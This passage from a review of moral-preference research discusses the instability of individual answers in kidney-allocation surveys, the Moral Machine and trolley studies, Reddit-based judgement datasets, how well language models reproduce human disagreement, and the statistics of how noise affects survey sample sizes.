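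They were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six points more often than they agreed with other people. This understates the difference, because the models compared for the same person each used one session, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained much less error. If the models of different people had also used one session each, their agreement would drop to about 65% in both studies, assuming that the errors of single-session models fall evenly across pairs and that the all-session models contain almost none. The gap would then be about 15 points. This is likely an upper estimate, since models fitted to 300 or more answers still contain some error, but the true gap is clearly larger than six points.

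The researchers checked whether randomness in fitting the random forests could explain their results. They refitted each person's model to 30 samples of that person's answers, and the most and least accurate of the versions they compared agreed on 90% to 98% of pairs. But these samples overlapped heavily, whereas two sessions share only the repeated pairs. The check therefore rules out unstable fitting as the explanation, but not the shortage of answers.

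### A larger study over fewer sessions

Keswani and colleagues repeated the design with many more people. Each session again had 60 pairs, now with eight facts about each patient. The repeated pairs appeared twice per session. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions, and the analysis covers only those 404.

On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated pair of patients between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly split, either two against two with the rest equal or four against four.

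The researchers also fitted a model to each session and measured how much each person's models agreed beyond chance. They call disagreement between these models "model instability". Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. (The paper's text once calls this correlation positive, but its figure shows the decline.) Noise alone would make two sessions disagree equally often whether they were two days or ten days apart, so the decline suggests that something drifted, though the effect is very small.

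Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants at the midpoint on each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | How the fitted models behaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few facts, and increasingly on one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Followed the same trend from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Relied on many facts throughout |
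| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Relied on the most facts, with large shifts in their weights |

The researchers suggest that these groups change their preferences in different ways. In the first two groups, the trend towards one dominant fact is hard to attribute to noise, which would not be expected to make models simpler over time. The evidence about the last group is weaker. Random answers make a fitted model spread its weights over facts that the person ignores, and make those weights jump from session to session. These participants also answered faster than the group with unstable answers and stable models. The paper reports that their shifts in weights grew strongly across sessions, with a correlation of 0.74, but its measure adds each new shift to the earlier ones, so it can never go down. Many people in this group may have been less careful.

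The formula for model stability adds up the agreement between each session and the next, so a participant with five sessions has four terms and a participant with three has only two. If the researchers applied it as printed, some people could have been put in an unstable group because they completed fewer sessions.

The paper also rejects the idea that the changed answers are just random noise, because they occurred more often on difficult pairs and among people who weighed many facts. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts more changes on close pairs even though all of its variation is random. The link with difficulty therefore doesn't show whether people had a reason for changing their answers.

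### What instability does to predictions

For each participant, Keswani and colleagues trained neural networks on 80% of the answers and tested them on the rest. The networks that followed the Bradley-Terry form had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both.

Some of that gap would remain even if a model had learned every participant's values correctly. If a participant gives her dominant response 80% of the time, a model that always predicts that response will still be wrong 20% of the time. The unstable participants also supplied noisier training data, which makes a model less accurate. The published error rates combine the two effects. To separate them, researchers could score each model against people's dominant responses to the repeated pairs instead of against single answers.

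When the researchers trained one model on half of everyone's answers, the gap between the two groups was only five points. But the pooled model had a higher error rate in every group, so the smaller gap doesn't show that pooling solves the problem. The gap may have narrowed because the model predicted the steady participants badly. The difference in model type mentioned earlier also matters here, since the pooled model was a version of GPT-2, an early language model, and received the differences between patients as text.

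The clearest evidence of lasting change comes from testing individual models on later sessions. In the group that was unstable on both measures, the error rate rose significantly with the number of questions since training for three of the four training sessions tested. Constant noise would have made the error rate high but flat. For models trained on the first session, the regression implies an increase of roughly three points between the 10th and the 100th later question. Even the steadiest group showed a small increase in most cases. The participants may have been changing their priorities or getting more careless.

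### Which changes should count?

Whether a model should follow a change depends on why the person changed, and different causes can leave similar traces in the data.

| Why the answer changed | What repeated choices would show | Should the model follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The options are close and the person wavers | Switches back and forth on close pairs | No, but it should register that the pair is close |
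| The person wasn't paying attention | Occasional contrary answers, even on easy pairs | No |
| The person got tired or bored | A lasting shift, often towards fewer facts | Usually not |
| The person reached a better-considered view | A lasting shift, possibly towards fewer facts | Usually yes |

Unlike the effects of the other causes, those of the first two don't build up over time, and a researcher with enough repeats can identify them reasonably well. Repeats don't help much in telling boredom from better judgement. Keswani and colleagues give both as possible explanations for why some participants came to rely on fewer facts. These participants may have been saving effort, in which case their early answers represent them better, or they may have worked out what they cared about by making choices, in which case their later answers do.

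Tiredness is a little less likely as an explanation because sessions took about 22 minutes and were nearly two days apart on average, so people had time to recover. Boredom with the task could last much longer. Inviting the same people back after several months could show whether they had been bored or had settled on a view, since only those who had been bored should start weighing more facts again.

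Another approach is to show a participant her own conflicting answers and ask which one she stands by. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out such inconsistencies to people who weigh many facts in each decision. The participant's reply would also be noisy, but she would give it while seeing both earlier answers.

Following every change also increases statistical error. A designer might fit a model only to a participant's latest session to capture her current view, but models fitted to one session of the imaginary respondent got about 6% of pairs wrong, even though that respondent never wavered. Using all the sessions reduces this error but blends old views with new ones. If most change is noise, as the retests of dilemmas suggested, blending usually does less harm than using only the latest session, though it does the most harm to the few people who really have changed their minds.

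None of this shows whether a lasting change was an improvement. A participant may decide to ignore patients' dependents because she has thought about fairness to childless people, or because she has stopped picturing the families involved. Her choices would look the same in both cases, and even someone who knew her reasons would need a moral view to say which change was for the better.

### Asking people for their reasons

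Having people think aloud is a more direct way to find out why their answers change. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. All 20 discussed two of the pairs that had produced unstable answers in the study by Boerstler and colleagues. They split 14 to 6 on one pair and 12 to 8 on the other.

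Four of the 20 people changed their minds about which facts mattered while explaining their views. One said that a patient's working hours should be irrelevant but later, while comparing two patients, began to treat working hours as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. A survey would have recorded only that working hours had started to influence this person's choices.

Six participants expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some said that more information could change their decision. This suggests that answers may be unstable partly because people imagine missing details differently each time. One participant chose a patient partly by imagining that the patient's dependent was a child who would be a young adult ten years later. Someone who pictures a toddler one day and a teenager the next may answer differently, even if she is paying full attention and her values haven't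 changed. Repeating the question more times would reveal that her answers vary but not why, whereas stating the dependent's age would remove the cause.

The interviews also revealed consistent rules that would look like noise in a simple model. Half of the participants used cut-offs or other rules that don't fit the usual weighted sum, in which two dependents count twice as much as one. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependents, and one explained that "the suffering is enormous in both situations", whether one child loses a parent or two do. Some counted waiting time only from about five years, because the interviewer had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. One gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

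Suppose a participant with the yes-or-no rule about dependents compares a patient who has two with a patient who has one and has waited slightly longer. She chooses the one who has waited longer every time. An additive model that gives dependents a large weight predicts the opposite and counts all her answers as errors. But her response stability is 100%, so the mistake is in the model. Repeated questions can thus show whether a model fits badly because the person answers inconsistently or because the model is unsuitable, which single answers can't do.

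*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) builds such rules into models of individual people. Each model learns how one person transforms the facts before combining them. The paper reports high accuracy on several datasets of kidney choices, including those from Boerstler and colleagues.

Asking people to explain their choices may prompt them to invent reasons, or to revise a view they would otherwise have kept. When Keswani and colleagues asked participants in the larger study how strongly each fact had influenced them, the reports fitted the choices worst among people with stable answers, probably because those people named more facts than they used. The difference between the groups was only just significant, and it disappeared when the researchers compared rankings of the facts instead. Interviews are most useful for suggesting rules that researchers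 can then check for in repeated choices.

### Letting people decline to choose

All the surveys described so far in this section forced participants to pick a patient. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients can choose either one and still follow a consistent policy. Her recorded choices will nevertheless look unstable. An obvious remedy is to let her say that she can't decide, but researchers then have to interpret that answer.

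*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot study in which two groups answered 15 questions about kidney patients. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while the other 62 people could choose to flip a coin instead.

| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the less popular patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
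| Allowed to flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People in the second group flipped a coin in 30% of their answers. If a coin flip means that the person sees no difference between the patients, it should count as half a vote for each, which would give the less popular patient 23% of the votes. Discarding the coin flips would give that patient 11%. Neither figure matches the 17% that the patient received in the first group, where people had to choose.

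We can estimate from the figures that, if the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient. Many people who declined to choose therefore had a leaning, but they may have considered it too weak to act on or preferred not to be responsible for the outcome.

McElfresh and colleagues turn several explanations of indecision into models. In the simplest, people flip a coin when the patients seem too similar. The coin has a fixed appeal *λ*, and *d* is the difference in value between the patients, so that

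P(coin flip) = *e*^*λ* / (*e*^*λ* + *e*^*d* + *e*^(−*d*))

With *λ* equal to 1, the chance of a coin flip is 58% when the patients are equally deserving and 27% when the difference is 2. In other models, people are undecided when both patients seem very deserving, when neither does, or when each is better in some respect. The explanation matters because a person who sees no difference between two patients should be content with any tie-breaking rule, while a person who feels torn may want a doctor to look at the case.

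In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave similar questions to language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rarely chose the coin flip. Replacing it with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made some difference for a few models, but all the models remained far more decisive than people.

Even without a coin-flip option, the models' answers varied little. They went against the majority of human respondents in 0.2% to 6% of cases, depending on the model, while the respondents did so in 17%. The researchers see this as a failure to represent human disagreement, which is reasonable if one system will advise a whole population. But the 17% comes from many people with different values, and the studies with repeated questions show that one person also gives nearly the same answer every time when a choice is easy. The comparison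 therefore doesn't show that the models are more rigid than a person.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller language models on 3,960 answers from 132 people, including coin flips. None of the four had chosen to flip a coin before training. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases that the participant had decided, and they did not flip one in more than 75% of the cases where the participant had. If people in this dataset flipped coins about as often as in the pilot study, a model that chose at random when to flip a coin would make about 70% of its flips in cases that the participant had decided.

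The training setup may explain much of this failure. The prompts described the two patients but not the person answering, and a pair that one person finds impossible to choose between may be easy for another. Without information about the person answering, a model can learn how often people are undecided, but it has little chance of learning when a particular person will be.

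## Large surveys: how much people disagree with one another

The studies described so far included a few hundred people at most, partly because repeated questions take up so much of each participant's time. Researchers who want to know how values vary across whole populations usually survey many more people and ask each person each question only once.

### Forty million decisions about a driverless car

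The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made on the site between June 2016 and December 2017, roughly 17 per person.

Each dilemma shows a car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and either outcome kills one group of characters and spares the other. The user clicks the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from twenty types that include a boy, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat.

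Each session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, young against old, fit against unfit, high social status against low, and women against men. The thirteenth is random. All the dilemmas also vary in three other attributes, for a total of nine: whether sparing a group requires the car to swerve, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

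The site's software keeps the two sides as similar as it can apart from the attribute under test. In an age dilemma, for example, every boy on one side faces a man or an elderly man on the other. In a number dilemma, the two sides start out identical and one of them then receives extra characters. The supplement by Awad and colleagues defines the average effect of an attribute as a difference between two probabilities. For age it is

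effect = P(users spare a group, if it is the younger) − P(users spare a group, if it is the older)

Because the other attributes vary at random, their effects average out in this comparison. But passengers can't jaywalk, so the researchers estimated the effect of crossing legally only from dilemmas with pedestrians on both sides, and the effect of being a passenger only from dilemmas without traffic lights.

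The effect for age was 0.49. One side is always the younger, so the probabilities of sparing each side add up to 1, and this effect means that users spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. Only two attributes had larger effects: sparing humans over pets, at about 0.6 on the paper's chart, or 80% of decisions, and sparing more characters, which was slightly above age. The effects were smaller for sparing people who cross legally, people of higher status, fit people, women, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest effect was a preference for staying on course, at 0.06, meaning users chose it 53% of the time.

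With this much data, sampling error is negligible (the standard error of the age effect is 0.0008). But a large minority of decisions went against even the strongest preferences. Users spared the pets in about one decision in five, and in the number dilemmas they killed the larger group in up to a quarter of decisions, although it contained a copy of everyone in the smaller one. Some of these users may have objected to swerving or wanted to punish jaywalkers. Others may have been joking, curious about the site or confused by the pictures. Awad and colleagues found larger effects among users who had opened the written description of a dilemma. This would happen if misreading the pictures adds noise, though people who read descriptions are probably also more careful.

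### Differences between groups and between countries

About 493,000 users filled in a survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. No characteristic reversed any of the nine preferences or changed one by more than 0.1. Men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, for instance, but they still spared them more often than not. The paper gives this difference as 0.06%, but its regression measures differences in probability, so the figure is presumably six percentage points. Awad and colleagues conclude that individual variation is not essential information for policymakers.

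That conclusion covers only the variation that these six characteristics predict. Two women of the same age, income, religion and politics may disagree about whether to spare a child or three pensioners. If every demographic group splits 75 to 25 on a question, demographics explain none of the disagreement, even though a quarter of each group disagrees with the majority.

For countries, the researchers calculated the nine effects separately in each of the 130 places with at least 100 respondents, put them on a common scale, and used a clustering algorithm to group places with similar profiles. It produced three clusters:

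- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster contains many East Asian and Islamic countries, such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, along with France and some territories with French ties.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women and fit people. The weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers and the moderate preference for sparing people who cross legally varied little between clusters.

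Some of these differences correlate with other facts about the countries. Users in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly (a correlation of 0.41), and users in more individualistic countries were more inclined to spare the larger group. Users in countries culturally closer to the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, also gave answers closer to American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Random clicking would not produce such patterns, so they are good evidence that the site measured something real.

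Differences between countries are small compared with the disagreement inside each one. On the paper's chart, most countries have an age effect between roughly 0.4 and 0.6, which means that users spared the young 70% of the time in a country at the low end and 80% at the high end. Two people, one from each of these countries, would answer such a dilemma differently 38% of the time. The rate would be about the same for two people from a single country in the middle of the range.

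The countries with the fewest respondents are also measured poorly. A hundred people who each complete one session give about 200 answers on age, so the estimated effect of age has a standard error of about 0.06, while the effect varies by only 0.2 across most of the world. The clustering gives such a country the same weight as one with 448,125 respondents.

### Who took part, and objections to the scenarios

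The users chose to visit the site. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. To see how much this mattered, Awad and colleagues divided their American respondents into groups by age, gender, income and education, and reweighted the groups to match census data. Every effect kept its direction and rank except the weak preference for pedestrians.

This is reassuring about the four characteristics used for the weighting. But the weighting also assumes that a young woman who seeks out a website about fatal car crashes has the same values as one who doesn't, which the researchers call a strong assumption. They argue that their users resemble the people most likely to adopt driverless cars early, but they advise policymakers against treating the results as conclusive evidence of what a society wants.

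Bigman and Gray (2020) raise a more fundamental objection in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They argue that people appear to want lives treated unequally because the survey format forces them to choose whom to kill. When Bigman and Gray let people ask for equal treatment, people overwhelmingly did so.

In the original article, Awad and colleagues partly answer this by noting that users could follow simple rules, such as always letting the car go straight on. That rule ignores who the victims are, so people who wanted equal treatment could have used it, but few seem to have done so. If 6% of users always stayed on course and everyone else was indifferent to swerving, the effect would be 0.06, as observed. But it takes some thought to find such a rule halfway through a game that presents every character's age and profession as relevant. When McElfresh and colleagues offered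 a coin flip, people often chose it, so the options on the screen clearly affect what people choose.

Both results may be accurate. A person can want the law to treat everyone equally and still, when forced to choose, spare the child. A machine would learn to favour children if it were trained on the forced choices, but not if it were trained on answers about the rule. Surveying more people would not settle which it ought to learn. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers who reject a popular preference will have to explain why, but not that the commission should have followed public opinion.

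Another objection is that the scenarios are technologically unrealistic, because the car knows for certain who everyone is and who will die. The researchers concede this but say they needed the simplification to keep the project tractable. Critics also object that such crashes hardly ever happen. The researchers reply that society should agree on how to handle them however rare they are. In their accepted manuscript, they add that opinions may change once driverless cars have killed identifiable people.

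The effect sizes also depend on how the site paired the characters. Women almost always faced men, and the old always faced the young. The researchers calculate that if half of the dilemmas had matched similar characters, such as women against women, five of the effects would have been about half as large, while the effects of swerving, being a passenger and crossing legally would have grown. So the values of 0.49 for age and 0.06 for staying on course don't measure the relative moral weights of the two.

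### Trolley problems around the world

The Moral Machine site also includes three classic sacrificial dilemmas about a runaway trolley heading for five people. In Switch, a bystander diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person there. In Footbridge, the bystander pushes someone into the trolley's path. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*.

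In every country, people found the sacrifice most acceptable in Switch, less so in Loop and least so in Footbridge, but how acceptable they found each one varied considerably between countries. People were less willing to sacrifice one for many in countries with low relational mobility, where it is hard to leave old friends and partners and find new ones. The researchers suggest that refusing to sacrifice anyone signals loyalty, which is more valuable where relationships are hard to replace.

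The shared order of the dilemmas is a more reliable finding than the differences in level between countries. Careless answers pull every percentage towards 50%, which shrinks the gaps between the three dilemmas but doesn't reorder them. But careless answers can create false differences between countries. If 80% of attentive people accept the sacrifice in Switch, but a fifth of a country's respondents click at random, the survey will record 74%.

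*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma in Eastern, Southern and Western countries in a culturally diverse sample* (Bago and colleagues, 2022) reports a more controlled test in 45 countries. The researchers repeated American experiments that varied whether the agent uses physical force on the victim, as in pushing, and whether the victim's death is the means of saving the others or a side effect. People everywhere judged the sacrifice less acceptable when it involved physical force. In the American experiments, physical force had mattered more when the death was the means. The researchers found this again in Western countries, but in Eastern and Southern countries the result depended on which participants they excluded.

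They also found no strong link between a country's individualism and its judgements. The Moral Machine did find a link between individualism and sparing the larger group, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, since choosing whom a car should spare differs from judging someone who pushes a man off a bridge. Still, a cultural difference found with one kind of moral question may not hold for another.

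### Everyday conflicts

On the Reddit forum *Am I the Asshole?*, users describe something they did in an everyday situation, such as shutting the door on a salesman before he could speak, and other users vote on who was in the wrong. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) gathered 626,714 of these judgements on 32,766 anecdotes for *SCRUPLES*. In the part of the data for which they reported frequencies, 54.4% of judgements blamed the other person, 29.8% blamed the user who posted the anecdote, 8.9% blamed nobody, 4.8% blamed everybody and 2.1% asked for more information.

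The verdicts have their own biases. People who post tell the story from their own side, which may be why the verdicts so often favour them. Commenters can also read earlier verdicts before giving theirs. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to each post, which makes the judgements more independent, but not fully independent.

To measure how divisive the anecdotes are, they estimated the error of an ideal predictor that knew exactly what share of the community favoured each verdict, but not which verdict a particular commenter would give. This error would be 0 if everyone agreed, 0.69 if two verdicts were equally popular and 1.61 if all five were. The estimate was 0.74, so even for a predictor that knows the exact shares, guessing a commenter's verdict is on average slightly harder than calling a coin toss.

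People agreed more about simpler questions. Lourie and colleagues also took short phrases from the anecdotes, such as "putting parsley on my roommates scrambled eggs", and asked paid workers which of two actions was less ethical. The ideal predictor's error on these questions was 0.50, the same as for an 80–20 split. Without the surrounding story, people had fewer details to weigh differently.

An average of this kind doesn't show how many anecdotes are nearly unanimous and how many are evenly split. Counting them directly is unreliable because half of the anecdotes have eight judgements or fewer. If 80% of the community would side with the author, eight judgements will still be unanimous 17% of the time.

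Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected more judgements per case. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset has 51,776 judgements on 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum, about 32 each, and records the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable instead of only the majority verdict. They sorted the dilemmas by the size of the majority:

| Share of people in the majority | Dilemmas |
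|---|---|
| 50–60% | 324 |
| 60–70% | 324 |
| 70–80% | 324 |
| 80–90% | 323 |
| 90–100% | 323 |

The table sorts everyday dilemmas into five bands of equal size, with a fifth nearly unanimous and another fifth close to evenly split. Natural data would be unlikely to fall into equal bands, so the researchers probably balanced them. If so, we can't use the table to estimate how common each kind of dilemma is on the forum, but we can say that both kinds occur in the hundreds.

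Russo and colleagues also kept only the verdicts that the author was or wasn't in the wrong. They say these make up 98.6% of the total, but the two shares they report, 63% and 27%, add up to 90%. In the earlier data, about 14% of judgements blamed everybody or nobody. A dataset with only two verdicts leaves out these judgements, though the people who made them may not have been undecided.

### Can language models stand in for people?

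Surveys are expensive, and a language model can answer thousands of questions for a few dollars. If its answers varied the way human answers do, researchers could question the model instead of a sample of people. Russo and colleagues tested this by asking ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then comparing the share of "acceptable" answers from each model with the share from people.

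The best single models missed the human share by 0.23 to 0.25 on average. A panel that drew each answer from one of the ten models did slightly better, at 0.22. The models did well when people agreed, but on the dilemmas that divided people most, the panel missed by about 0.3 and the GPT models by 0.34, usually because they gave the same verdict almost every time.

A useful baseline for these figures is a program that ignores the dilemma and always reports that 50% of people find the behaviour acceptable. In the most divided band, where the true share is between 40% and 60%, its average error would be about 0.05, far smaller than that of any of the models. Because the five bands are equal in size, its average error over the whole dataset would be about 0.25. The models are clearly better than this program at identifying which behaviour people condemn, but their estimates of how people divide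 were hardly better overall and much worse where opinion was split.

One reason may be that asking a single model 32 times is more like asking one person 32 times than asking 32 people. The model's answers vary because it picks its words with some randomness, which resembles response noise more than differences between people. Russo and colleagues tried to create different respondents by telling the model to answer as a forum user of a given age and gender, or with a given political leaning, but the match was no better than the best models achieved without such instructions.

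The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 categories. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

The researchers then gave the model a different set of values to apply each time, drawn from those that people had mentioned in dilemmas on the same topic. The average miss fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and in the most divided dilemmas from 0.31 to 0.05. The overall drop is a real improvement, but the drop for divided dilemmas is harder to interpret because the program that always reports 50% would do equally well there. The method also needs people's written explanations as input, so it can't replace a survey, though it may extend one.

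The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. People judged the original posts, while the models were given summaries that another model had rewritten to disguise their source, which may have removed details that divided people. The researchers also discarded the 93% of posts that a model could still identify as coming from the forum, so the 7% they kept may be unusual. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But Dickerson and colleagues found the same excess of agreement in other models on a different task, choosing between kidney patients. On this evidence, language models are poor substitutes for a sample of people on the questions that divide people most.

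### What one answer per person leaves open

Single answers can't separate lasting disagreement from wavering, as the kidney question with the 53–47 split showed. If 60% of respondents say that a man was wrong to skip his brother's wedding, for example, the population could be any of these:

| Population | Result of asking once | People who would give the same answer if asked again |
|---|---|---|
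| 60% always blame him and 40% never do | 60–40 | 100% |
| Everyone is torn and blames him 60% of the time | 60–40 | 52% |
| 64% lean towards blame and 36% against, and each person gives their dominant response 86% of the time | 60–40 | 76% |

The last row assumes responses about as stable as those to that kidney question, and is probably the most realistic for a close case. A larger survey would not distinguish the three.

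Average effects like those of the Moral Machine combine how many people hold a preference with how consistently they act on it. If a fifth of users always spared the women and the other four-fifths spared the men 52% of the time, users would spare the women in 58% of dilemmas overall. That is an effect of about 0.17 in the women's favour, even though most users lean slightly towards sparing the men.

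Models trained on such data inherit the ambiguity and add to it. Lourie and colleagues point out that when an ordinary model gives a verdict a probability of 0.5, this can mean that half of the community would choose the verdict, or that the model can't predict whether everyone or no one would. They changed the model's final layer to predict a range of possible values for the share of people who would choose the verdict, instead of one number, which distinguishes the two cases. But the shares still come from people who each voted once.

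Some users may have seen the same dilemma twice, although Awad and colleagues say this is extremely unlikely for any given user because there are about 26 million possible dilemmas. Users completed 2.86 million sessions, and some kinds of dilemma have few versions. An age dilemma with one character on each side has only 108. If the software picks group sizes evenly and doesn't block duplicates, the two age dilemmas in a session will be identical in at least one of every 2,700 sessions, or about a thousand sessions in total. That would be enough to estimate from the public data how often users contradict themselves, to within about three percentage points. The estimate would probably be too low, because users answer the two dilemmas minutes apart and may remember their first answer.

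## How sample size governs the error: the statistics

If a survey finds that 55% of respondents would give a kidney to Patient A, a second survey of different people will probably produce a slightly different figure. The gap between such a figure and the true share in the population is the sampling error. Its typical size is called the standard error. For a share *q* estimated from *n* people who each answer once,

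standard error = √(*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*)

With 1,000 people and a share of 55%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and about 95 in 100 such surveys give a share within two standard errors of the true one. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people, because *n* is under a square root. The formula assumes the researchers drew people at random and people's answers don't influence one another.

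To show that A has a majority, researchers usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a majority for one side when opinion is evenly split, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Together these standards require the share to be about 2.8 standard errors away from 50%, so

*n* = 2.8² × *q*(1 − *q*) / (*q* − 0.5)²

For a true share of 55%, that is about 780 people.

### What noise costs

Now suppose that 55% of people favour A, but everyone gives the opposite answer with probability *e*. The recorded votes for A come from A's supporters who answer as they mean to and B's supporters who slip. If *p* is the true share, the recorded share is

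*q* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

With *e* at 15%, close to the rate on the controversial kidney pairs, the recorded share is 53.5%. Random slips don't cancel out, even in a large survey, because the larger camp has more people who can slip and so loses more answers than it gains. A survey of a million people would still give a figure very close to 53.5%.

Noise that flips each answer with probability *e* multiplies the majority's distance from 50% by 1 − 2*e*. Detecting the majority then takes a sample roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as large.

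| Chance of giving the opposite answer | Recorded share for A | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0% | 780 |
| 5% | 54.5% | 960 |
| 15% | 53.5% | 1,590 |
| 25% | 52.5% | 3,130 |
| 40% | 51.0% | 19,600 |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) finds the same factor when language models are trained directly on human comparisons. Its upper limit on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*e*), so keeping the same guarantee takes 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many comparisons. The paper also shows that random slips bias an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. With 15% slips on top of the model's own randomness, a score gap of 1 looks like 0.67 and a gap of 3 looks like 1.5, so strong preferences shrink more than weak ones. The paper's corrected method removes this bias on average if the slip rate is known and is the same for every comparison.

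Moral choices don't meet that condition, since people answer less consistently when the options are close. Unequal noise can reverse a majority. Suppose 55% of people favour A but pick B by mistake a quarter of the time, while the 45% who favour B pick A by mistake 5% of the time. Only 43.5% of the recorded answers would then favour A, and a larger survey would make the researchers more confident in the wrong result.

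### Why single answers can't reveal the noise

As in the earlier examples, single answers can't show how much slips affected a recorded share of 53.5%. A population in which exactly 53.5% favour A and nobody ever slips would produce the same data as the noisy one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove the general result in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*: single anonymous answers determine the average preference but not how much of the disagreement is lasting.

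Asking people twice distinguishes the two populations. With 15% slips, a person's two answers differ when exactly one is a slip, which happens 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of the time. Without slips, they never differ. A researcher who observes 25.5% can calculate that *e* = 15%, and then that *p* = (0.535 − 0.15)/0.7 = 55%.

Saravanan and colleagues' version of this calculation doesn't require everyone to slip equally often. They subtract the rate at which one person's two answers differ from the rate at which two people's answers differ. In the noisy population the result is 49.8% − 25.5% = 24.3%, and in the population without slips it is 49.8%. The result is zero if everyone is equally torn, and it grows with lasting differences between people.

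Only part of the sample needs to answer twice. If 200 people do, the standard error of the estimated slip rate is about 2 points, and an error of that size would change the corrected share by only 0.3 points. But the correction can't recover the information lost to noise. It scales the distance from 50% back up to its true size and scales up the sampling error by the same factor, so with 1,000 people the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.3 points.

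Asking the same question twice can't distinguish a person who wavers from one who has no preference and picks at random because the survey demands an answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that researchers can measure the second group by letting people decline to choose. In their simulations, 512 single answers per question, plus at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with the option to decline, were enough to sort questions reliably into noisy, divided and undecided ones. Their mathematical guarantee would require more than 9,000 repeated pairs for a single question of this kind. Such guarantees cover the worst case, so they are a better guide to how the required sample grows than to how large it must be.

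The method assumes that the errors in a person's two answers are independent. Someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it, which makes noise look like a firm view. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* describes a similar approach from psychology, the true-and-error model, which also assumes that preferences stay fixed over short periods. Researchers therefore have to wait long enough for people to forget their first answers but not so long that their views change.

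Rankings offer another way around the problem. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), rankings of three or more options can reveal hidden types of respondent, which paired comparisons can't. This fits the value of repeats, because someone who ranks three options in effect answers three linked questions.

### More people or more answers from each

Suppose that the budget allows 1,000 answers to one question. The researchers could ask 1,000 people once or 100 people ten times. To compare the designs, we can split the variance of an answer into the part that comes from lasting differences between people and the part that comes from noise within each person. If *n* people give *k* answers each and their errors are independent, the average has

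variance = between-person variance / *n* + within-person variance / (*n* × *k*)

Extra answers from the same people shrink only the within-person part, while extra people shrink both.

In the running example, 55% of people choose A with probability 0.85, and the rest choose it with probability 0.15. The between-person variance is 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.7² = 0.121, and the within-person variance is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.128.

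| Design | Total answers | Standard error of A's recorded share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, one answer each | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 100 people, ten answers each | 1,000 | 3.7 points |
| 100 people, unlimited answers each | Unlimited | 3.5 points |

Asking 100 people ten times each estimates an average only about as precisely as asking 186 people once each, and even unlimited further answers from the same 100 people would barely improve the estimate. To estimate an average, researchers should therefore ask as many people as possible.

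This advice changes if people are expensive to recruit. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

*k* = √((cost of recruiting a person / cost of one answer) × (within-person variance / between-person variance))

The best design in this example takes about five answers from each person if recruiting someone costs as much as 25 answers, and two if it costs as much as four. To calculate this, researchers need to know the two variances, which they can't measure without collecting some repeats first.

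### Learning what one person thinks

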